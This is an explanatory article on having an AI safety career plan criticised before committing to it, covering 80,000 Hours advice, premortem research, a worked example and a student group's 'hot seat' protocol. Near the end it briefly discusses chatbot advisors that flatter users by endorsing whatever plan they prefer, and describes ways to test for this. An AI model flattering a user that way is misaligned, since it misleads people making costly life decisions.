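# Having Your AI Safety Career Plan Criticised Before You Commit

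## What the advice is and where it comes from

Red-teaming a career plan means asking other people to look for ways it could fail before its author commits to it. The author shows a draft to a few friends or advisors, who can often spot doubtful assumptions that seem obvious to the author. The author then tries to understand the reasons behind each objection and decides whether to change the plan.

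80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that offers free career guidance, states this advice clearly in *How to investigate your career uncertainties and make a judgement call*, part of its planning series. Its staff report that the people they advise often find showing their plan to others the most helpful step at that stage. This is an observation from practice, and people can find a step helpful even if it doesn't improve their careers.

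### 80,000 Hours and its advisors

80,000 Hours is named after the number of hours in a working life. Benjamin Todd and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded it, and it grew from a lecture into a student society and then a full organisation, according to 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team*. It belongs to the network around effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money. In its *Half-year update* (2026), the organisation reported reaching 50 staff. It runs a website, a podcast, a video programme, a job board, a headhunting service and one-on-one advising.

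Most of this work now concerns AI. 80,000 Hours announced the change in April 2025, in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. A year later, 80,000 Hours (2026) described its focus as the "existential-scale" problems that advanced AI could create: systems that seek power against human interests, extreme concentration of power among a few people, and biological threats that AI makes easier to produce. It still calls itself cause-neutral, meaning it would move to another problem if it came to think that problem more pressing.

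Its staff know the AI safety field well and can tell an applicant which parts of a plan look unrealistic. But they start from the view that AI is the most pressing problem, so they are probably not the best people to challenge that assumption.

80,000 Hours' one-on-one team holds free video calls with people who are choosing or changing careers. Each advisor has 10 to 12 calls a week, largely about AI safety but also about biosecurity, nuclear risk and other areas, according to the 2026 recruitment notice *Open position*. Criticism is part of the job, and in the notice 80,000 Hours seeks advisors who can be warm and supportive while "pushing back thoughtfully on someone's assumptions when it matters". On the team's sign-up page, *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, the organisation reports that 76% of the people it has advised changed their plans to something higher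 impact. The advisees reported this themselves, and the call may well have shaped their idea of impact, so the figure is stronger evidence that calls change plans than that the new plans are better.

Two people who ran this work have spoken publicly about what they learned from it. Michelle Hutchinson, who has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford, joined after setting up the Global Priorities Institute there. Hutchinson (2020), then Head of Advising, said the calls were meant to help people clarify their most plausible paths and the key uncertainties in choosing between them. She is now Director of Studio and Strategy, and the studio team produces the organisation's podcast. Huon Porteous now directs career services, and Laura González Salmerón manages the advisors.

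Alex Lawsen, a former mathematics and physics teacher, managed the advisors until 2023. That August he joined Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving. He is now a senior program officer there and works on the governance of AI companies, according to his staff profile, *Alex Lawsen*. He also sits on the board of 80,000 Hours.

### The term "red team"

The term "red-teaming" comes from military exercises, in which a red team plays the enemy and tries to defeat its own side's plan. Computer security specialists adopted the practice, and organisations hire people to break into their systems before a real attacker does. In AI, red-teaming usually means trying to make a model misbehave. At a 2025 conference, for instance, academics, regulators and civil society advocates stress-tested chatbots in a workshop that its organisers describe in *Red Teaming Generative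 AI in Classrooms and Beyond* (Tech Policy Press, 2025).

People in effective altruism also apply the term to ideas. The organisation Training for Good ran a Red Team Challenge in which teams picked a belief to criticise. Its list of options, *Red Teaming Topics*, included the claim that the 21st century could be the most important ever. A career plan can be criticised in the same way because it consists largely of beliefs about which problems matter, what the person is good at, and who will hire them.

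Criticising a career plan differs from testing security in two ways. A security test has a clear result, because the intruder either gets into the system or does not. A critic (here, anyone the plan's author asks to find fault with it) can only offer an argument, and it may take years to find out whether the argument was right. Also, a military red team tries to win, whereas 80,000 Hours recommends critics who understand the author's aims and can be supportive while they challenge the author's thinking.

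80,000 Hours uses plainer language in its planning pages. It writes about getting feedback, finding partners who "critique each other's plans", and asking why one is "most likely to be wrong". It also suggests a premortem, which means imagining that the plan has already failed and explaining what went wrong. The organisers of a 2025 student workshop did call criticising career plans "red teaming", but both groups describe much the same practice.

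### The planning materials

80,000 Hours has published this advice in several forms, which differ mainly in how much time they take. In 2020 it released a long planning process with a worksheet. The announcement, *A new, cause-general career planning process*, listed eight steps, from clarifying one's ultimate goals to putting the plan into action. "Cause-general" meant that the prompts would work for any global problem. Feedback is part of the seventh step, investigating key uncertainties.

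The process is now an eight-part course, 80,000 Hours' *Career planning series*, for people willing to spend a couple of hours a week on their plan. Readers arrange for criticism at the start, by looking for a friend to work through the course with or writing down the names of two or three people they could discuss their plans with. In the suggested routine, a reader fills in one section on a Sunday, talks it over with someone during the week and revises it the following Sunday.

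80,000 Hours' *Career planning template* is shorter and suits someone who wants a complete rough draft in an afternoon. It has a section for ranking uncertainties, then steps for getting feedback and updating the plan.

The career guide explains the reasoning behind the exercises. 80,000 Hours announced that Penguin Random House would publish a revised edition as a book in late May 2026. Todd's *I'm publishing a book* describes three new chapters, on the skills that will be most valuable as AI advances, the most pressing AI risks, and making career decisions. Todd also expanded the material on career planning and on people further into their careers.

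80,000 Hours' 2026 guide, *How to make your career plan*, advises readers to seek feedback once they have drafted a main plan, alternatives, a fallback, a review date and a way of handling the risks. By then they have clarified the plan enough to "ask the right questions" and are probably still uncertain about many things. The guide also advises them to speak to someone else if they are in doubt when they later review the plan. The earlier edition told every reader to discuss the review with another person, because others are better at spotting the sunk cost fallacy, the habit of continuing with something because of what one has already put into it.

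The advising team gives slightly different guidance about its own calls. It says that applicants do not need a worked-out plan, and that talking earlier "might be better", because an advisor can then help them decide where to focus. Both pieces of advice make sense if the conversations have different purposes, since someone with no plan can use help choosing which questions to answer, but a plan has to be written before anyone can criticise it.

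### Plan A, Plan B, Plan Z and the other basic terms

The three-plan format comes from *The Startup of You*, a book by Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn. Hoffman compared a career to a new company, which has a broad aim and much uncertainty about how to reach it. In the 2026 guide, 80,000 Hours illustrates the format with Megan Cansfield, who was studying in Beijing when she decided to work on risks at the intersection of AI and great-power conflict. The first three examples below come from her plans, and the other two come from the organisation's planning materials.

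| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | The preferred route | Become an expert in multilateral relations, work up through the US government and advise on AI treaties |
| Plan B | The nearby alternatives if Plan A does not work out | Join a consulting firm that focuses on China or Asia, or find another national security or public sector job |
| Plan Z | The temporary fallback if both fail | Return to corporate intelligence and investigations, her earlier field |
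| Key uncertainty | An open question whose answer could change the plan | Whether the person needs a certain level of pay, which would rule out some jobs |
| Review point | A date or event, set in advance, at which the person reconsiders the plan | A year of job hunting without finding a new role |

Cansfield reviewed the common ways into policy, such as think tank internships and fellowships, but took a less conventional one: she answered an advert for a social media analyst at the US Embassy in Beijing. By 2025 she had a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank. Her Plan A had the right direction but did not predict her first job. This is roughly what 80,000 Hours expects of a plan, so it recommends a review every 6 to 24 months.

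A key uncertainty is a question the author already knows is open. Critics can add to the list by pointing out something the author has treated as settled. Suppose Cansfield had assumed that a policy career must begin in Washington. She would not have listed that as a question, but someone who knew of the embassy job could have shown her that it was one.

### Why plans for AI safety need outside criticism

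In AI safety, even a correct assumption behind a career plan can go out of date quickly. When 80,000 Hours changed its strategy in 2025, it explained that AGI could plausibly arrive within the next decade, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years before. Some of Lawsen's advice from 2023 has also aged. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that year, he described a programmer so fast that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave them no advantage. Anyone whose plan relied on being that fast would have had to check it again with each new generation of models, and a review every two years would have been too slow. 80,000 Hours argues that the right person can offer more current and more personal information than anything in a book or online, which is persuasive in a field that changes this fast.

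General claims about how soon AI will arrive do not translate directly into advice for one person. 80,000 Hours made this point when it introduced a May 2026 interview with Todd, saying that a new graduate and a senior government official have very different leverage, so each has to weigh career stage against the urgency of the risks. A plan can therefore be based on a sound forecast and still be wrong for the person who wrote it. An outsider who knows that person's situation has a fair chance of noticing.

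People also learn slowly whether they suit the work. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Lawsen gave the example of someone who writes occasionally, never publishes, and after two years still cannot tell whether the writing is any good. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, described doing something similar in an earlier research job, where she avoided showing people early drafts and delayed publishing so that nobody could tell her the work was poor. The job went fairly well, but by her own account she was never really open to failing at it. Lawsen thought a test of fit must be possible to fail. These are two people's recollections, but the difficulty seems likely to be common in research, where a project can take months and a mediocre result is hard to interpret. People can get criticism of a plan much earlier than a verdict on their work, though it is less reliable because the critic has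 not seen them do the job.

Competition for jobs is harder to judge from outside the field. Lawsen said that technical AI safety already had many people who were pretty good at mathematics and programming, but lacked people who were exceptionally good at a specific role. A career coach who has worked with more than 70 people trying to enter the field, and whom many AI safety organisations have turned down, goes further. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Building effective altruism* page, the coach calls the talk of a desperate talent shortage "deeply misleading". A newcomer could easily conclude that organisations will be glad of anyone competent, because 80,000 Hours puts the number of people working on the risks of advanced AI at only a few thousand and takes this as a sign of neglect.

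Other parts of the field do report a shortage. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, staff at Coefficient Giving write that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, but very few people are able to find and vet projects for them. The post is a recruitment notice, so its writers have reason to stress the need, just as rejected applicants have reason to doubt it. Still, both accounts can be true, because an organisation can be short of experienced grantmakers while turning away most of the generalists who apply. Someone with a career plan needs to know which of these markets it would lead into, and a person who has recently hired or applied in that part of the field is well placed to tell them.

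## Writing a plan that others can criticise

A critic can do little with a plan like "I want to move into AI safety and I think my programming would be useful", and most friends will just wish the writer luck. The 80,000 Hours template produces a plan that is easier to criticise, because it has prompts for reasons, rankings and likely failures, and another person can disagree with each of them.

Suppose a software engineer with four years' experience and twelve months' savings wants to do AI safety research. The engineer plans to resign, study machine learning for six months, finish a project, and then apply to research programmes, which give newcomers a mentor and a period of supervised work. The plan has a budget and a timetable, but it rests on several beliefs the engineer has not written down.

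### The prompts in the template

After the author has described Plan A, 80,000 Hours asks for the most likely reason it won't work out. The engineer might first answer "it's competitive", which nobody would dispute. It would be more useful to name the step and the cause: "Programmes will reject me because I have no published research." Someone who has selected applicants might reply that few of the people they accepted had published anything, and that applicants were usually rejected for another reason.

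The next prompt is about what the person would do in that case. 80,000 Hours' *Planning to adapt* gives an example close to the engineer's, in which someone with a job doesn't get into the master's programmes they want. That person can stay in the job for another year or apply in another discipline. The engineer will have resigned before the first rejection arrives, so the easiest Plan B, staying in the job, will no longer be available.

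"How are you most likely to be wrong about your plan?" is a broader question. The engineer could get a research job and still have been wrong, for example because the field needed good managers more than researchers. The engineer might answer, "I may be wrong that six months of full-time study will get me further than a year of evenings and weekends on a salary." A critic who has tried either approach can argue with that.

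Vague steps also need to be made specific enough to criticise. Lawsen told 80,000 Hours that a plan should include a plausible story of how it might help, and suggested completing a sentence borrowed from teaching: "I'll know I'm doing this well because…" The ending has to be measurable. For example, "study machine learning" could become "reproduce the main result of a published paper by the end of month three". A critic can then object that three months is too long or that the paper is too easy.

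In the template, writers also rank their key uncertainties by how easy they are to resolve and how much the answer would change the plan. The two rankings often conflict, and the template has no rule for combining them. 80,000 Hours' *How to make career decisions* suggests first identifying the information that could most change the ranking of options, then getting whichever part of it is easiest to get. The underlying idea is the value of information. In a footnote to its planning series, 80,000 Hours advises people to stop investigating once a test would take more than the information is expected to be worth. Even an easy test isn't worth doing if no possible answer would change the plan.

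The engineer's ranking might look like this:

| Key uncertainty | Effect on the plan | Ease of resolving it |
|---|---|---|
| Is it necessary to resign before applying? | Large: staying employed would save months of savings | Easy: read the programmes' conditions and ask |
| Would a programme accept someone with this background? | Large: the rest of the plan depends on it | Moderate: ask people who select applicants |
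| Does the engineer like research and do it well? | Large | Moderate: try some |
| How soon will AI do most research itself? | Possibly large | Hard: experts disagree |
| Which course to take first? | Small | Easy |

The top row is easy to overlook. The engineer has been asking only whether to resign, and 80,000 Hours warns against considering just one option. It cites a study of 317 strategic decisions in which managers who considered more than one alternative had their choices adopted more often and were less disappointed with them.

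### Putting numbers on the plan

Three things have to go right for the engineer. All the figures here are invented, and each is conditional on the steps before it. The engineer gives a 0.6 chance of finishing a good project, then a 0.25 chance of a programme place, then a 0.5 chance of finding a job before the money runs out:

0.6 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.075

So the plan has a 7.5% chance of working as written. Each step looked like a reasonable risk, and the engineer may well have felt much more hopeful than that about the plan as a whole.

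The programme place is the weakest assumption, because it is the step most likely to fail and every later step depends on it. Doubling its probability to 0.5 would double the total to 0.15. The other steps have less room to improve. A guaranteed good project would raise the total only to 0.125, and even a guaranteed job at the end would raise it only to 0.15. Small gains also matter more at the weakest step. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of a programme place adds 3 points to the total, compared with 1.5 for the job and 1.25 for the project.

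The engineer should replace the 0.25 with acceptance rates from the programmes on the list, adjusted for how the application compares with the others. Even a rough guess is useful, because a critic who would say one in fifteen instead of one in four can point that out, and the two of them can look into the disagreement. At one in fifteen, the total falls to 2%.

### Assumptions that AI safety plans tend to share

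#### When transformative AI arrives

Nearly every plan in this field relies on a view about when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Todd told 80,000 Hours in May 2026 that several people with strong forecasting records saw a 10% chance that AI research and development would be automated that year. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic had put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. Todd watches for this automation because each AI company could then run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers. The research group Forethought thinks it is quite plausible that AI would then make five years of progress in one year. People at the AI companies see the newest systems first, but they may underestimate the obstacles. Forecasts like these can change within months, so a plan should state which forecast it uses and when that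 forecast was made.

In his 2023 interview, Lawsen argued that the year when a person can expect to have the most impact is different from the year when AI is most likely to arrive, because people get better at their work. So not everyone who expects AI soon should start working on it at once. He imagined a 50% chance of AGI within ten years and a 50% chance in the twenty years after that. Someone who would be far more effective after a decade of training might then do best to accept little impact if AGI comes early. Rodriguez said a similar argument had relieved her guilt about not working on AI governance, because if AGI came within a few years, the people who helped would be mid-career specialists in the field, unlike her.

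Todd's advice starts from three scenarios:

- The AI companies are right. They automate AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows between about 2028 and 2030.
- Bottlenecks, including slower growth in computing power, delay automated research until the early 2030s.
- Current methods stop paying off, and progress stalls for perhaps several decades.

Some people argue for acting as if the shortest scenario were true, because the world would then be least prepared and each person's work would matter more. Todd counters that most people can help more if they have longer to prepare. Someone with ten years in government might have 10 or 100 times the influence of a new graduate. Todd's compromise is to plan for a scenario slightly longer than the shortest. Younger people should lean towards the medium term, while established people, who have less to gain from further preparation, can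 concentrate on the short term.

Neither of them writes it as a formula, but a simple one shows where they could disagree. Suppose that what matters is how useful someone is when AGI arrives. Let *p* be the chance that it arrives before their training ends, *k* how many times more useful the training makes them, and *L* how many times more their work counts if AGI comes early. If they contribute nothing during training, and would stay at their present level without it, training is the better bet when

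*k* > 1 + *L* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

With Lawsen's even odds and no extra weight on early arrival (*L* = 1), ten years of training has to make someone more than twice as useful to be worthwhile, or more than six times as useful if early work counts five times as much. Lawsen's reasoning holds up, but his ten-year example looks weaker given Todd's forecasts. A decade of training begun in 2026 would end after AGI had arrived in Todd's first scenario, and probably in the second.

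The engineer's preparation takes about a year. Even assuming a 10% chance of AGI in that time and that early work counts five times as much as later work, the preparation is worthwhile if it makes the engineer at least about 1.6 times as useful. Timelines therefore matter less here than the choice of preparation. Lawsen was wary of new graduates teaching themselves through independent research, because they get little feedback or mentoring and later employers find the results hard to judge. Most of the people he was excited to see do independent research were already fairly senior researchers in other fields. He also thought that anyone offered a job doing the work they consider most important should usually take it, because the job is good preparation too.

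#### Which skills stay useful

Todd (2025), in *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*, argued that AI lowers the value of skills it has and raises the value of those it lacks. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Todd gave the example of radiologists, who spend only about a third of their time analysing images. AI does that part well, yet employment of radiologists has risen. Todd also advised starting from what is valuable now and then asking which parts are hard for AI, such as work that is messy or depends on management and social skills.

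This is awkward for an engineer who wants to spend six months learning to code machine learning experiments. By May 2026, AI was already very good at software tasks that take a person several hours. The engineer might do better to spend more time learning to choose experiments and spot misleading results, though a critic could reply that people learn those things by running experiments. Any list of safe skills will also go out of date. In SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026), Todd recommends that people keep moving to whatever bottleneck AI can't yet clear, so a plan should include how long its author expects a skill to stay scarce.

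#### What the field lacks

The engineer assumes that AI safety mainly needs more technical researchers. Todd said in May 2026 that more of them "would still be great", but that many organisations surveyed by 80,000 Hours named operations (management, hiring, accounting and finding offices) as their biggest shortage. He also saw large needs in communications and in policy and government, and thought people could move into such roles within a couple of months. 80,000 Hours already considered the surveyed organisations impactful, but the engineer should at least explain why research is a better choice than, say, running a research group's technical operations.

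#### Fit and money

Lawsen often met people who thought it was "technical or nothing". He also described strong programmers who tried to become something closer to philosophers because they had heard that this work mattered most. He expected most people to be much better at one such role than the other, and thought this difference usually mattered more than which role was better on average. The engineer's plan should therefore include evidence of a talent for research in particular. Four years of good software work is stronger evidence of programming ability than of the ability to choose a research question.

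The engineer has twelve months' savings, but half will be gone before the first application. 80,000 Hours advises changing Plan A if Plan Z would be intolerable, for instance by first taking a job that allows more saving. The engineer's Plan Z, returning to software engineering, assumes that employers will still be hiring engineers with a year's gap, which is another forecast about AI.

### The premortem and its evidence

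For a premortem, the engineer might imagine that eighteen months have passed, the savings are gone and no research job has come, and then explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method for teams in a 2007 article in *Harvard Business Review*. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, and each person independently writes down reasons, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They then take turns reading them out, and the leader uses the list to strengthen the plan.

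According to *The premortem*, an online review of the research, a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. The study did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein cited it but misstated the result, writing that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a study of help for smokers at a health centre, also misreports the result, describing it as a 30% gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes.

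Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. According to *The premortem*, the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. After the students thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, which is a fair guess for many career plans but not all.

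Better evidence on the quality of the reasons comes from Gallop and colleagues (2016), described in the same review. They recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, divided them into teams of four to six, and gave them 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams brainstormed and others held a premortem. A panel of experts who did not know each team's method judged that the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. These teams were also better at spotting dangers that people had missed in the real project the exercise was based on.

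The engineer can probably do this alone. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found no significant difference in confidence between students who did a premortem alone and those who did it in groups. But the study had only 43 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

Imagining their own failure can lead people to blame things outside their control. *Problems with Premortems* (2021), by Linnea Gandhi, Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, reports three preregistered studies and a pilot in which a total of 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it also led people to blame factors such as luck or the weather, and they took no more action to improve their results. The engineer might write "there were too many applicants"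 and stop there. To correct this, the engineer can add to each reason something they did or failed to do, such as "I spent five months on courses and one on the project."

People can also find good reasons why a plan might fail and still not change it. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams who produced an average of 17.8 reasons why their game might fail. Excessive complexity was among the main ones, yet few teams simplified their design. Listing reasons for failure may not reduce overconfidence either. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, failed to reproduce an earlier finding that students made more realistic predictions after listing reasons they might do badly in an exam. A premortem is an easy way to add to the list of uncertainties, but the plan's author may need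 another person to ask what will change as a result.

Asking a chatbot to list the key uncertainties is quicker still. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict which uncertainties would most affect their own forecasts for 15 questions about world events and 59 college basketball games. They then compared the predictions with the points on which repeated forecasts actually disagreed. The two lists overlapped less than randomly shuffled ones. Before one game, a model named free throws as a possible deciding factor, but its forecasts differed over how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier match. The study didn't test career plans, but the engineer shouldn't treat a chatbot's list as complete. Having it assess the plan several times in separate conversations, and noting where the assessments disagree, would be closer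 to the method that worked.

### The page to send

By now the engineer has several pages of notes, and few people will read them all. 80,000 Hours suggests cutting a long plan down to Plan A, ideas for next steps, and uncertainties. It helps to add what would change the author's mind, so that critics know which objections would matter most. The engineer's page could read:

| Part | The engineer's version |
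|---|---|
| Plan A | Resign in three months, study machine learning for six, finish one research project, apply to research programmes, then find a job in technical AI safety. Savings last twelve months. Estimated chance of success: 7.5%. |
| Next steps | Choose a paper to reproduce. List programmes, deadlines and entry conditions. Give notice at work. |
| Key uncertainties | 1. Is it necessary to resign before applying? 2. Is a one-in-four chance of a programme place realistic? 3. Is there any sign of research ability, as opposed to programming ability? 4. Will AI soon do the kind of work this project is meant to demonstrate? |
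| What would change the plan | Evidence that programmes accept people who prepared while employed. A realistic chance of a place below one in ten. A convincing case that operations or engineering roles would suit the engineer better. |

The engineer should send the page before giving notice, while all of these answers can still change the plan.

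## Choosing critics and running the critique

The engineer has a one-page plan and three months before the resignation date, which is enough time to ask several people for criticism. The choice of critics matters because one may easily spot a flaw that another would miss.

| Critic | Knows well | Probably doesn't know | What to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend or close colleague | The engineer's habits, finances and past decisions | AI safety | The whole page |
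| Peer with a similar plan | What studying and applying are like at the moment | How programmes choose between applicants | The whole page, in exchange for theirs |
| Specialist | The daily work and the standard for getting in | The engineer | One or two questions |
| Advisor | Many other people's plans and the range of jobs | The engineer, and the details of some specialisms | An application, then a preparation document |

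Friends are easy to underrate as critics. In *Michelle Hutchinson on what people most often ask 80,000 Hours* (Hutchinson, Wiblin and colleagues, 2020), an interview for the organisation's podcast, Hutchinson said that much of what an advisor adds is being a sounding board who asks questions and perhaps red-teams the plan a little. She said a friend could often do this as well because the friend knows more about the person's situation. The advisor's advantages were a fairly good sense of the whole field and practice at finding the decisions that matter most.

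Peers can criticise each other's plans. The partners that 80,000 Hours recommends can also suggest options and give moral support. Hutchinson once had a similar arrangement with a friend who ran an organisation and had no manager. They held each other to their commitments and questioned whether each other's plans were realistic. It is also easier to ask for several hours of someone's time when you offer the same in return. But two people trying to enter the same field have often read the same websites, and may have picked up the same mistakes.

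Only a specialist is likely to know whether a one-in-four chance of a programme place is realistic. But specialists may also be future employers, and 80,000 Hours warns that they are probably informally interviewing whoever they talk to. The engineer may therefore hesitate to tell them about an abandoned project or a weak grasp of statistics, and should discuss those problems with a friend first.

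### Wording the request

80,000 Hours recommends sending one or two specific questions, instead of the whole plan, to people the planner doesn't know well. Hutchinson advises senders to attach a CV, explain in one line why they are writing to this person and in another what they want, and keep the request small. She once sent a grant application on virtue ethics, a subject she knew little about, to a few leading philosophers in the area. She recalled that two out of three replied and agreed to look it over. Her interviewer, Robert Wiblin, said he answered most short emails with a clear request, but typically not long ones that left him unsure what the sender wanted.

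The engineer could write to someone who selects applicants for a research programme and ask:

> I'm planning to leave my job, study machine learning and move into AI safety research. Does that sound like a good idea?

This invites reassurance. A busy stranger can say yes and wish the engineer luck, and would have to be a little rude to say anything else. A better version is:

> My plan depends on getting a place on a programme like yours, and I estimate my chance at one in four. I have four years of software experience and no publications. Which of my assumptions is most likely to be wrong?

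The second question lets the specialist help by naming a fault, and it gives them a number to disagree with. But most people asked for a fault will find one, even in a good plan. The engineer can then ask whether the fault is serious enough that the specialist would act differently in the engineer's place.

### What happens in an advising call

In 2020, Hutchinson described her calls as lasting between half an hour and an hour. She started by asking which problems the person thought most pressing and what they wanted to achieve. Together they then went through the options, tried to rank them, looked for the key uncertainties and settled the next steps. She usually aimed to leave people with two or three clear favourites and a way to test each.

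At that time the team could speak to one in five to one in ten applicants. The calls were most useful to people who shared 80,000 Hours' views about which problems matter, had few connections to effective altruist organisations, and could move to another city. The team turned down some applicants because their plans were already good. Hutchinson mentioned people who arrived with a solid plan and only wanted it checked, which she thought "really not that necessary". So someone who had done all the preparation in the 80,000 Hours template might have been a low priority.

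The current terms, set out in 80,000 Hours' *Talk through what's happening in AI*, are more encouraging on this point. The organisation offers a second opinion on decisions such as leaving a job, and promises to test the person's reasoning. But it now concentrates on people who could make a big difference soon, which often means at least five years' work experience. The engineer has four, but this isn't a strict rule and the form takes about ten minutes, so it is worth applying. An automated system does the first review and sometimes makes the decision without a person checking it. Applicants hear back within about two to three weeks, well before the engineer's resignation date.

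An advisor has to learn a lot about a stranger in little time. Hutchinson said that if someone had many options, she might have only a couple of minutes for each. Wiblin, who used to give this advice, remembered that gathering basic facts took up much of the call, and that he could easily have missed something important. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hutchinson said young people with many options often wanted to be told which was best, and that advisors "just can't tell them".

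Hutchinson also described a mistake from before she joined the organisation. A woman working at an effective charity asked her whether to found her own, and Hutchinson advised her to spend longer learning about the sector first. The woman founded the charity anyway, found experienced mentors, and it went extremely well. Hutchinson's reasoning was sensible, but it rested partly on a worry about a lack of mentors that turned out to be unfounded.

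People who want criticism should say so at the start of the call. Hutchinson spent much of her time encouraging people, since many were too pessimistic to apply for competitive jobs. She found it hardest to help people who politely went along with the conversation and said afterwards that they had wanted something else. According to 80,000 Hours, advisors don't usually review CVs or cover letters or help with interview practice.

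Abigail Hoskin, an advisor at 80,000 Hours, reported in *We're the 80,000 Hours Career Advising team* (Effective Altruism Forum, 2023) that 75% of her advisees had rated their call six or seven out of seven for usefulness. Advisees have also consistently named the preparation document as one of the most valuable parts of the process. 80,000 Hours has shared a copy that anyone can fill in, so applicants who don't get a call can still do that part.

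### AI models as critics

80,000 Hours also offers an AI career advisor, which it labels experimental and makes available without an application. Addison, Luca and Cheng (2026), in *AI Uplift for Careers*, explain that it runs on Anthropic's Claude Fable and can search the organisation's job board and remember what users tell it. Users gave it an average of 6.0 out of 7 in 911 responses. The rating request appears after the advisor's fourth message, so the ratings reflect early impressions.

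A chatbot that praises every plan is no use as a critic. The developers test for one form of this with cases they call "the rationally pessimistic user", in which someone correctly suspects that a job is too much of a stretch for now. They check that the advisor doesn't respond with meaningless encouragement. But the engineer may be too optimistic about the programme place, so the chatbot would have to raise a doubt that the engineer hasn't expressed. This is harder, and a model that passes the developers' test could still fail to do it.

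The engineer can check for flattery by describing the plan in two separate conversations, once as someone eager to resign and once as someone inclined to stay. If the chatbot agrees both times, it is probably following the engineer's preference. JP Addison, who wrote the post, has seen the AI advisor give answers with too much or too little confidence, and recommends discussing its conclusions with a friend or mentor. 80,000 Hours staff may read the conversations.

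### The Hot Seat Protocol

A group can organise the whole process for itself. EA at UCLA's *Hot Seat Protocol* is a set of instructions and templates that a student effective altruism group at the University of California, Los Angeles, produced in 2025. It is for two to six people, who take turns in the "hot seat". Each person's plan goes through four stages:

1. **Written memo.** The person describes the problems they care about, what might solve them and how their own work would help. They list their skills, savings and contacts, three plans, next steps and biggest uncertainties.
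2. **Red-team session.** The others criticise the plan for two hours and comment on the memo, and the group agrees on a list of actions.
3. **Revision.** The person changes the plan, completes any easy actions and decides what help to ask for.
4. **Blue-team session.** The others spend two hours on practical help, such as making introductions, finding courses or improving a CV.

In the protocol, "Plan A" means a "moonshot", the career that would follow if nearly everything went right, rather than simply the preferred route. The engineer should tell the group which meaning applies, or they may spend the session asking for a more ambitious plan.

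During the red-team session, the group also lists the skills Plan A depends on. For each skill, the person in the hot seat estimates three percentiles relative to others in the area: their current level, the level they could reach in one or two years, and the level the plan requires. The engineer might claim the 80th percentile for programming but only the 20th for choosing research questions, and say the plan needs the 70th for both. The critics can then dispute the figures. A group of students may not know what level an employer expects, so it would help to get the third figure from a specialist.

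Each critic also wears a "hat", an assigned point of view. There are eleven, and groups can invent more. Three of them attack the beliefs behind a plan:

- The Digger looks for blind spots and tests assumptions. For the engineer, this could mean asking why resignation has to come before the first application.
- The Evidence Checker asks what the person's confidence is based on, and would want to know where the one-in-four estimate came from.
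- The Model Challenger questions beliefs about how the world works, including AI timelines. This critic could ask what happens to the plan if AI can run routine experiments by the time the engineer has learned to.

Others look for risks, alternative routes, practical obstacles or signs of burnout. The person in the hot seat chooses the hats before the session, and the critics divide them up. Choosing their own hats lets people avoid the criticism they most need. The template's example selection is the Astronaut, who asks for bigger goals, the Concretizer, who asks for small next steps, the Heretic, who questions conventions, and the Boundary Setter, who guards against overwork. It includes none of the three above. A group of four has three critics, so the engineer could choose the Digger, the Evidence Checker and the Model Challenger.

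A group of four needs eight two-hour meetings, so each member spends sixteen hours, four of them on their own plan. Weekly meetings would take two months, and the engineer would have to go early in the rotation to leave time for changes. EA at UCLA reports that many people in its pilot thought this was the most valuable thing the club had done. It gives no measurements, such as how many plans changed or whether the changes worked out.

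### Assigned and sincere disagreement

Using the hats means assuming that people can argue usefully from an assigned point of view. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested a similar assumption about the devil's advocate, a group member assigned to argue against the majority. Nemeth describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In the first, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for an injured person, and all of them initially favoured a low sum. The messages that appeared to come from the other members had been written in advance. In some groups everyone agreed. In others, one member argued for a high sum, with identical arguments whether the member was sincere or the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

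Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced sincere disagreement produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while participants who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending their original position.

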